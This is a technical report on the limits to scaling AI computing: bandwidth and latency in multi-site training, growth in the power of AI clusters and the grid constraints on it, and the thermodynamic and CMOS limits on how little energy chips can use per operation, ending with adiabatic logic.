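Running a finished model is easier to scale up than training one. Requests from different users are independent, so a company can serve twice as many people with twice as many GPUs.

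### Training across several sites

A single training run can also use several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites. For Gemini, Google put one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 accelerators and used data parallelism between the groups, both within and between data centers, according to *Multicluster training*. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers.

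Data parallelism suits long distances because the sites only have to exchange gradients, once per step, but the gradients are large. By the assumptions above, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would train a model with 13 trillion parameters and take about 0.12 seconds per step. If each site receives two 16-bit numbers per parameter in each step, it needs a connection of about 3.4 petabits per second. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a similar range for very large multi-site runs, 4 to 20 petabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that data parallelism over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters.

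Distance also adds delay. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber, or 48 for the round trip. The round trip is about 6% of the 0.8 seconds per step that the same assumptions give for a run the size of Grok 4's, but about 40% of a 0.12-second step.

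Developers can reduce both problems by letting each site train alone for a while. If the sites combine their results only every 100 steps, traffic falls a hundredfold. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method works this way, and a newer version lets sites continue when some hardware fails. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective. Several companies have used low-bandwidth methods to train models with billions of parameters, though these are still far smaller than the leading models.

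Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 a network of sites could support training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, compared with 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 for a single campus. The network can support larger runs because it draws electricity from several regions. Adding sites does not get around the limit on batch size, since all the sites must share the same batch.

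## AI computing clusters and the supply of electricity

Companies' AI clusters have grown much faster than the machines on the TOP500. This is partly because chips have improved, but companies have also put many more of them into each cluster and bought the electricity to run them.

### More chips and more power

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on about 500 AI machines from 2019 to early 2025. They ran automated web searches for each 12-day window, used a language model to pick out possible machines, and checked these by hand. To qualify, a machine had to stand on a single campus, use chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest one at the time. The trends are based on the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Speeds are theoretical peaks for calculations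 with 16-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues estimated a machine's electrical power from the number and type of its chips if the owner had not disclosed it.

| Leading AI clusters | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times |
| Power, including cooling | 2.0 times |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34 times |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times |

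A cluster's speed is the number of chips times the speed of each chip. Both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total speed grew about 2.5-fold. Speed is also power times efficiency, which grew 2.0-fold and 1.34-fold a year. Their product is 2.7, which agrees with the first estimate within the error of the fits. On a logarithmic scale, power accounted for 70 percent of the growth in speed and efficiency for 30 percent. The gain in speed per chip also came partly from electricity, because power per chip rises by 25 percent a year if total power doubles while the number of chips grows 1.6-fold.

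Summit, the fastest machine at the start of 2019, needed 13 megawatts with cooling. By March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit and used 23 times the power, so most of the gain came from added power, and efficiency improved only 2.5-fold. The record speed grew less than twofold a year, more slowly than the trend for the top ten, because Summit had been far above that trend in 2019. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few missing machines could shift these rates.

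Private money drove the growth of AI computing clusters. Leading company-owned clusters became 2.7 times as fast each year, compared with 1.9 times for those of governments and universities. The hardware for Colossus, a company-owned cluster, cost about $7 billion. El Capitan, which is government-owned, cost $600 million and has 22 percent of Colossus's 16-bit speed.

### The projection for 2030 and the sites of 2026

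Pilz and colleagues extended these trends to June 2030:

| Date | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 0.3 gigawatts | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 300,000 | 0.6 gigawatts | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 500,000 | 1 gigawatt | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 800,000 | 2 gigawatts | $50 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 million | 9 gigawatts | $200 billion |

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" projects that, if current trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will need two million chips and nine gigawatts of power. It concludes that the chips and the money could be found, but presents the electricity supply as less certain. Two million chips would be between 1 and 27 percent of the world's production in 2030, depending on how fast factories expand. Nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no industrial site has ever used that much.

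So far, the largest sites are ahead of the projection. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first. In November 2026 it had 1,037 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing hardware alone). Cooling and electrical losses add about 20 percent at Amazon's sites, so the whole facility needs roughly 1.24 gigawatts, more than projected for June 2027. The next two are Colossus 2 with 946 megawatts of IT power and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch AI estimated these figures mostly from satellite images of cooling equipment and from permits, and expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

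The record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity doubled every 7 months. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt doubled about every 23 months and that increased power accounts for 70 percent of the growth in capacity.

The sites under construction suggest a somewhat slower pace. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from New Carlisle's present size to Fairwater's in about a year and a half would be a doubling every 16 months. But companies have turned empty land into working data centers in under two years, so another site could still overtake Fairwater by then.

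None of the tracked sites comes near nine gigawatts. OpenAI's Stargate project should pass that figure by 2029, but only across its seven US sites combined. A developer who wants nine gigawatts for one training run in 2030 will probably have to connect several sites.

### The world's AI chips together

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, defined as a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by that of NVIDIA's H100. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, and that the equivalent of 16 million were running at that time. The single machine that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030 would be equivalent to 20 million H100s by a similar measure.

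Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the 16 million would have become about 32 million by July 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the sites Epoch AI tracked that month were equivalent to about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 44 million. The true number is uncertain, but either figure would mean that capacity at least doubled in seven months. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and more slowly since, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

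Epoch AI (2025) estimates that AI chips and their supporting equipment could draw up to about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with every chip running at full power. It multiplied the number of chips sold by the rated power of each, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networks, cooling and losses. Epoch AI puts this maximum at about 5 percent of the average load on the US grid, 2.5 percent of China's and 90 percent of the UK's. Few countries could therefore host an AI industry of this size.

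SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, plans to build 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. That is comparable to the whole industry's recent additions.

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts a further 75 percent increase in 2026. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of US economic output in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own income, so the pace of investment also depends on what lenders and shareholders think of AI.

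### What delays a gigawatt

An owner with the money for a large data center still has to get electricity to it. Before connecting a large customer, the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand, works out which lines and transformers would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. New power plants also queue for a connection, and their median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

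The queue is slow partly because US operators charge almost nothing to join it and handle requests in order of arrival. Developers therefore apply for projects that have no customers yet, or for the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000 to connect new power plants. When a project drops out, the grid upgrades it would have paid for may not be built, and the operator has to redo the studies for others behind it. In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Many of those data centers will never be built, but the operator can't easily tell which.

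Equipment is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers cannot expand that quickly. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* lists transformers and power electronics among the other shortages.

Data centers also need permits, which depend on local politics. In a March 2026 Gallup poll cited by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), 71 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their own area.

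Scarcity has pushed up prices in some places. In PJM, the largest US grid, electricity suppliers pay power plants to be available when demand is high. These payments, set at a yearly auction, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. Works in Progress reports that they would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects waiting for a grid connection had received one.

### Power plants on site

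Generating electricity on site is the quickest way to avoid the queue for a grid connection. When Colossus started up in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days this way. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods.

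Many developers want to copy this on a larger scale. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers. However, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's work, developers had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity but were constructing only 5.6 gigawatts. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030.

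On-site power has technical drawbacks as well. A grid has spare plants to cover breakdowns, but an isolated data center has to buy its own spares. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines for a gigawatt of computing, and turbines are hard to get. The load is also difficult to follow because it can swing by more than half the site's capacity within a second, so operators need batteries to smooth it. Some companies have settled for rows of small, inefficient gas engines, according to *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* (Mural, Pherwani and colleagues, 2026).

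Another approach is to use the existing grid better. Operators build it for the few hours of highest demand each year, so much of the equipment stands idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024. If US data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent by using less power at peak times, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, according to Ostrovsky. That cut equals switching off for 22 hours a year. But owners of expensive chips want to run them without interruption, and the technical problems of cutting back safely are not yet solved.

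### A barrier or a price

People who see electricity as a real barrier can point to these delays. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint on the largest AI clusters. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity, though it assumes this rather than demonstrating it. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. The IEA's forecast is cautious for the same reason. It expects electricity use by AI data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, growth of only 25 percent a year, and thinks bottlenecks have made faster scenarios less likely.

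Others think that companies will get the power if they pay enough. Ostrovsky argues that US generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, and that energy is cheap compared with the chips that use it. A rough calculation supports the second point. At Epoch AI's figure of $29 billion per gigawatt, a data center that lasts five years costs $5.8 billion a year to own. Electricity at Oak Ridge's rate of a million dollars per megawatt adds $1 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total cost by only about 15 percent, whereas a year's delay would waste a fifth of the investment if the company had already bought the chips. Data center companies can therefore afford turbines and batteries that would be too expensive for an aluminum smelter.

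The evidence so far supports this second view, at least for the largest sites. The power of the largest site has doubled every 10 months since 2024, slightly faster than Pilz and colleagues found for earlier years, so electricity does not yet seem to be limiting growth there. Satellite tracking by the IEA also shows that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months.

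When turbine factories are full, a company that pays more gets its turbine sooner, but another buyer waits longer. The total supply grows only when manufacturers build new factories and operators build new lines, and both take years. The high forecasts for 2030 therefore look doubtful. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) quotes a RAND Corporation forecast that AI data centers may need up to 327 gigawatts by then. The IEA expects all the world's data centers, including those unrelated to AI, to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. A result between the two seems most likely, with limited electricity slowing but not stopping the growth of AI computing by the end of the decade.

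### How long power can keep doubling

Even if companies overcome every delay, electricity use cannot double every year for long. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours would be around 3 percent of world demand in 2030, which implies a total of about 32,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 3,600 gigawatts on average. New Carlisle needs about 1.24 gigawatts. If the power of the largest site doubles every year, the time until it uses a given share of the world's electricity is

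years = log₂(share × 3,600 / 1.24).

By this calculation, one site would use 1 percent of the world's electricity 4.9 years after November 2026 (in 2031), 10 percent after 8.2 years (early 2035) and all of it after 11.5 years (2038).

The dates hardly depend on the exact inputs. If New Carlisle's true power is 1.4 times the estimate, the dates come half a year earlier. If world electricity output grows by 3 percent a year, the last date comes half a year later. Doubling the world's output would delay the last date by only one year.

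All AI data centers together would reach the limit sooner than the largest single site. They needed about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to 1 percent of the world's average electricity output. If their demand doubled every year, they would need 10 percent of that output in 2029 and all of it by the end of 2032. The largest site would then still use only about 2 percent, but it could keep growing only by taking electricity from other data centers and other users.

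Money would probably limit the size of a computing cluster before the supply of electricity did. At $29 billion per gigawatt, a site that used 1 percent of the world's electricity would cost about $1 trillion, one that used 10 percent would cost $10 trillion, and one that used all of it would cost over $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

Slower growth would postpone the limit by decades, but computing power would also grow much more slowly. The last column of this table assumes that efficiency continues to improve 1.34-fold a year, or 19-fold in a decade.

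| Power of the largest site | Uses 1 percent | Uses 10 percent | Uses everything | Gain in speed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2031 | 2035 | 2038 | 19,000 times |
| Doubles every two years | 2036 | 2043 | 2049 | 600 times |
| Triples every five years | 2042 | 2052 | 2063 | 170 times |
| Stays the same | never | never | never | 19 times |

The third row uses the growth rate the IEA expects for all AI data centers until 2030. In the last row, the leading cluster's speed doubles every 2.4 years, about a third as often as it did between 2019 and 2025.

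## The lowest energy at which conventional chips can compute

If the leading machines stop drawing more power, they can get faster only by becoming more energy efficient, and chips that work like today's cannot keep doing so forever. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit, and CMOS circuits have a higher minimum of their own.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. *Metastable Dynamical Computing with Energy Landscapes* (2026) models a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. The bit is 0 when the particle is in the left valley and 1 when it is in the right. To erase the bit, the machine must bring the particle to the left valley, whichever valley it started in.

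Before the erasure the particle could be in either of two states, and afterward it can be in only one. The bit's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, therefore falls by k_B ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb heat Q gain entropy Q/T, and so

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2.

The lowest energy at which conventional chips can compute is called the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), it is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed the principle behind this limit in 2012.

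The limit applies only to erasing information, but ordinary logic does this constantly. A NAND gate has four possible input combinations and only two possible outputs, so its output does not always determine its inputs. Reversible logic, which keeps enough information to run backward, could in principle avoid the limit.

Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit. *Metastable Dynamical Computing with Energy Landscapes* estimates that they give off about 10,000 times the necessary heat. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the energy for switching one gate as 10^−16 to 10^−13 joules, at least 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

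### Why a reliable switch needs more

In a rough model, heat carries an electron over the energy barrier in a switched-off transistor with probability e^(−E / k_B T) per attempt, where E is the barrier's height. If the barrier is only k_B T ln 2 high, the electron crosses half the time, and the bit's value is random.

NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion clock ticks per second, which gives about 4.6 × 10^27 chances of an error per year. To have only one error a year on average, it would need barriers of

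E = k_B T × ln(4.6 × 10^27) = 64 k_B T,

or 2.6 × 10^−19 joules, 92 times the Landauer limit. Because of the logarithm, much greater reliability costs little more. A million such chips could get by with one error a year between them if the barriers were 78 k_B T high.

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) uses a round figure of 100 k_B T, or 4 × 10^−19 joules per switch, as the minimum for reliable logic. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so chips that run them could use less energy per switch. At 0.7 volts, 4 × 10^−19 joules is enough to move about four electrons, while a gate that uses 10^−16 joules moves almost 900.

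### Wires and the minimum voltage

Wires add much more to the energy needed than the barriers do. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, and charging and discharging it uses energy equal to its total capacitance times the square of the voltage. For a wire 240 nanometers long at 0.7 volts, this is 2.4 × 10^−17 joules, about 60 times the minimum for a reliable switch. Markov reports that wires, together with the repeaters that refresh signals along them, use 30 to 60 percent of a conventional chip's energy.

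Lowering the voltage would help most, because energy falls with its square. The theoretical minimum for an inverter with ideal transistors is

V_min = 2 × (k_B T / q) × ln 2,

or 36 millivolts at room temperature. With so little voltage, a transistor that is switched on passes only four times as much current as one that is switched off. The circuit can barely tell a 1 from a 0, and Ho and colleagues think the error correction it would need would wipe out the savings.

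Practical minimums are several times higher. As voltage falls, circuits slow down, which gives current more time to leak during each operation. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that a circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers used the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Another argued for at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current for useful speed. Markov also gives about 0.2 volts as the limit and notes that simple circuits already reach it. They can use a hundredth of the usual energy, but they run slowly, so a designer needs many more of them to do the same work in the same time.

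### Adding up switches and wires

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu combined these costs into an estimate of the best efficiency that CMOS could ever reach. They chose 4-bit operations because short numbers take the least energy. Their formula for the energy of one operation is

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

The first term is for transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N the number of switches per operation. The second is for wires, where C is the capacitance per meter, L the length of wire each switch charges, and V the supply voltage.

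| Input | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^−20 joules | 10^−18 joules |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 0.2 picofarads per centimeter | 2 picofarads per centimeter |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 nanometers | 190 nanometers |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

Ho and colleagues base the range for N on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. Its 16 AND gates and 12 small adders take 368 transistors, and they assume that a good design could use 300. Typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at each tick, which gives an N of 30. The worst case adds ten times as many transistors for control and has all of them switch. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per tick. Even if only a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times as many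 as a plain 16-bit multiplier should need.

Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimeter since at least 2007. Better insulation could reduce it at most fourfold, since silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1. Spacing the wires farther apart would also reduce it, but would make the wires longer. The tenfold reduction assumed in the best case is therefore very optimistic.

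Ho and colleagues estimated the wire length from the H100's power. If a tenth of its transistors switch per clock cycle and all 700 watts go into charging wires at 1 volt, each switch charges 240 nanometers of wire, or five times the distance between neighboring gates. They assume this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. At the 0.7 volts they give elsewhere for current chips, the same calculation gives almost 500 nanometers, so the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

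These estimates leave out leakage. Older transistors that leaked 10 nanoamperes each would waste 520 watts on a chip with as many transistors as an H100, but the best FinFETs leak so little that the total would be about 0.01 watts.

### The result and the time left

The best and worst cases for the wires differ by a factor of more than 500,000, so multiplying out the extremes gives a range too wide to be very useful. Ho and colleagues instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from its range many times and records the results. They sampled on a logarithmic scale, so N, for example, was as likely to lie between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. They also let the inputs rise and fall together to a random degree, because changing one dimension of a chip may affect several inputs.

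The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) per operation. The standard deviation was 0.7 powers of ten, a factor of five in either direction. Putting the middle value of every input into the formula gives 9 × 10^15 operations per joule, with the energy split about equally between transistors and wires. The simulation's average is lower because the larger of the transistor and wire energies dominates their sum.

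*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the same study for a CMOS minimum of about 100 femtojoules per operation, 500 times as much. That minimum can't be right for 4-bit numbers, since the 5 nm test chip described earlier used about 10 femtojoules per operation.

The H100, released in 2022, does 1.4 × 10^12 sixteen-bit operations per joule at its theoretical peak. If an operation's energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule corresponds to 4.7 × 10^15 / 16 = 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's figure. GPU efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate the log₂ 207 = 7.7 doublings needed to reach the limit would take about 21 years.

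| Position in the distribution | Gain over the H100 | Doublings | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations low | 8 times | 3.0 | 2030 |
| One standard deviation low | 41 times | 5.4 | 2037 |
| Middle | 207 times | 7.7 | 2043 |
| One standard deviation high | 1,040 times | 10.0 | 2049 |
| Two standard deviations high | 5,200 times | 12.3 | 2055 |

The dates assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same pace until it reaches the limit. Progress would more likely slow before then, as the easier savings run out, so the limit could start to constrain progress years earlier.

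The limit also sets a minimum cost for computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, which cost $30,000 in 2023, uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became almost free, electricity would be the main expense. Even at the limit, a training run of 10^30 sixteen-bit FLOP would need about $95 million of electricity, compared with $16 billion on NVIDIA's current Rubin chip at peak efficiency.

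### What newer chips have used up

NVIDIA's data sheet lists 4 petaflop/s for Rubin with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit and 35 with 4-bit. The 50 petaflop/s that NVIDIA advertises for 4-bit numbers relies on skipping zeros. The chip's power rating rose from 1,800 watts to 2,300, according to an unofficial report in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. The higher rating gives these peak efficiencies:

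| Number format | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | Gain | Left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 times | 170 times |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 2.7 times | 150 times |
| 4-bit | not available | 1.5 × 10^13 | | 310 times |

At the old pace, energy efficiency would have risen 2.8-fold in four years. Rubin matches this with 8-bit numbers but falls far short with 16-bit ones, because NVIDIA devoted most of the new circuitry to short formats. At 1,800 watts, its 16-bit gain would be 1.6-fold, still well below the trend. Meta's MTIA accelerator had already reached 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

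So newer chips have achieved little of the 207-fold gain in the format that Ho and colleagues used for their comparison. The remaining factor of 170 is 7.4 doublings. At 2.7 years per doubling, chips would reach the limit 20 years after 2026, around 2046. With a 40 percent gain each year, each doubling would take about two years, and chips would reach the limit around 2041.

### How well the assumptions hold

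Rubin's figures also test the rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 should save a factor of 16, but Rubin's speed rises only 8.75-fold at the same rated power. The step from 16 to 8 bits gains slightly more than the rule predicts, and the step from 8 to 4 gains only half the predicted amount. Using 8.75 instead of 16 would put the H100 a factor of 380 below the limit rather than 207, a difference of less than one doubling. The rule matters more for double precision. Applied from 4 bits to 64, it puts the limit at about 18,000 gigaflops per watt, eight times AMD's projection for a zettascale machine, but extrapolating over four doublings of the number of bits leaves a lot of room for error.

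The low end of the voltage range is harder to defend. At 0.1 volts, even an ideal transistor passes at most 46 times as much current when on as when off, far short of the National Research Council's ratio of 10,000. Reaching that ratio takes at least 0.24 volts. If the range started there, the energy per operation at the middle of all the ranges would be 1.7 times as high. The estimate of negligible leakage is also doubtful at very low voltages, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, because designers would have to lower the threshold voltage too.

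Ho and colleagues' most serious omission is memory. They count only short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, as if every number were always close at hand. Reading a 4-bit number from the memory stacked beside a current GPU takes about 28 picojoules, enough energy for some 420 of Rubin's 4-bit operations or 130,000 operations at the limit. A chip at the limit would have to reuse each number that many times before arithmetic used as much energy as memory. Memory bonded directly on top of the processor, at 0.2 picojoules per bit, would reduce the required reuse to about 4,000 times.

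GPUs use only about 40 percent of the power in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI. GPUs that used less energy per operation would also reduce the need for cooling, but networks and general processors would need their own improvements.

Because of these omissions, real machines will probably stop improving well short of 4.7 × 10^15. But the limit applies only to present chips. The study excludes by definition other technologies that could go further, such as reversible circuits, analog circuits and chips that compute inside their memory.

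### The industry's own forecast

The best case for wire length assumes that neighboring gates are 2.5 nanometers apart, about five times the spacing of silicon's repeating crystal pattern. But in the 2022 edition of their roadmap, as cited by Ho and colleagues, chipmakers expect gate pitch to fall only from 48 nanometers to 38 by 2037.

IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), an earlier edition of the logic chapter, explains why the gate pitch should stop shrinking at about 38 nanometers. The channel needs to be about 12 nanometers long, because the drain weakens the gate's control over a shorter one. The metal contact between two gates needs about 14 nanometers, because a narrower one would have too much resistance. The remaining 12 nanometers are for the two layers of insulation that separate the contact from the gates. The roadmap projects that density will rise only through stacking after 2031.

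The roadmap also projects that the energy per switch will fall by just 11 percent per generation. Over the five steps from 2020 to 2034, that is a 44 percent reduction, equivalent to efficiency doubling about every 17 years. Heat would keep chips from using all of the gain in density. According to the roadmap, a phone-sized chip with enough cooling could do 14 times as much work in 2034 as in 2020, but only 3.8 times as much if its power per unit of area could not rise.

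The roadmap's values for 2037 leave much less room for improvement. A 190-nanometer wire with today's capacitance would use 1.4 × 10^−17 joules at 0.6 volts, only 1.7 times less than a 240-nanometer wire at 0.7 volts. With 300 switches per operation, the middle of the range, a 4-bit operation would take about 4 femtojoules. Rubin uses 66 femtojoules, so energy efficiency could improve by a factor of 16 instead of 310. Those four doublings would take until about 2037 at the old pace. Most of the savings would have to come from designs that switch fewer transistors per operation, since the transistors and wires themselves would hardly improve.

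However, the roadmap is a forecast of what companies can manufacture economically, and it has changed before. In 2017 it projected that gate pitch would stop shrinking at 24 nanometers, according to Design & Reuse. Intel has since made working transistors with gates 6 nanometers long, half the roadmap's minimum, Semiconductor Digest reports. Distances on a chip also depend on more than gate pitch. With the 3.2-fold gain in density that imec expects by 2038, the average distance between logic cells could shrink by a factor of about 1.8 even though gate pitch barely changes.

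Even so, the roadmap makes the lower half of Ho and colleagues' range look more likely than the upper half, at least for chips that manufacturers could mass-produce in the next two decades. An eventual gain of about 40 times over the H100 fits both the simulation and the industry's plans better than a gain of 1,000 times.

### The far limits of physics

Some limits would apply to any computer, whatever its technology. Quantum mechanics restricts how fast a system with a given energy can change from one distinct state to another, and the physicist Seth Lloyd used this to calculate that a system with energy E can do at most

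2E / (πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With the entire mass of one kilogram converted to energy, this gives 5 × 10^50. Hans Bremermann had derived a similar figure in the 1960s, about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. By the same formula, an operation that takes a nanosecond requires only 1.7 × 10^−25 joules, far less than the Landauer limit.

Markov reports that limits of this kind would let Moore's law continue for another 150 years by Lloyd's calculation and 600 years by one from Lawrence Krauss. Markov concludes that these limits are too loose to matter for practical computers. Engineers have also got around many limits that once looked firm, such as the resolution of 193-nanometer light. Markov therefore recommends checking how close real machines can come to a limit and which of its assumptions an engineer could change. The Landauer limit is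 also loose by this test, because conventional chips use far more energy than this limit for wires and reliability.

The limit that Markov considers reasonably tight comes from the distance signals must travel. David Fisher showed in 1988 that even an unlimited number of processors cannot speed up a computation indefinitely if each takes up space and signals travel at a finite speed. In t steps, a signal can reach a number of processors proportional to t² on a flat chip or t³ in a solid block. Each can do at most t steps of work, so together they do at most about t³ steps on the chip or t⁴ in the block. A computation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat chip and T^(1/4) in a block.

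For a trillion steps, that is about 10,000 on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block, ignoring constant factors. The block keeps this advantage only if its height can grow along with its width. Stacking two or three layers shortens some wires, but the stack still scales like a flat chip.

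## Hardware that could use less energy than conventional chips

The energy minimum that Ho and colleagues calculated applies to chips that repeatedly charge a wire and discharge it to ground. Other hardware could recover the charge, work at a lower voltage or send less data over wires. None of it can replace CMOS yet, though several kinds have worked in the laboratory.

### Recovering the charge

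When charge flows through a transistor, the heat released equals the charge times the voltage across the transistor. Charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V takes a charge of CV. In an ordinary chip, the supply stays at V while the wire rises from zero to V, so the voltage across the transistor averages V/2. Charging the wire therefore loses ½CV² as heat, whatever the transistor's resistance, and discharging it to ground loses another ½CV².

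Adiabatic logic uses a supply that rises gradually, over a time T, so that the wire's voltage stays just behind it. The current is CV/T. Across a transistor with resistance R the voltage is then only RCV/T, and the loss is

CV × RCV/T = (RC/T) × CV².

If the supply voltage takes 100 times as long as RC to rise, the loss is 1 percent of CV² instead of 50 percent. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply with the same loss.

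Running the chip at half speed halves the loss per operation. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter, and two such chips do the work of one for half the power. But slowing down helps only up to a point. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the full loss as

E = (RC/T) × CV² + E_fixed + P_leak × T,

where P_leak is the leakage power and E_fixed covers losses that do not depend on speed. The best T makes the first and last terms equal, and any slower operation wastes more through leakage than it saves. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated one type of adiabatic gate and traced the losses that remain to three causes, including an unnecessary charging of the output that nobody had reported before.

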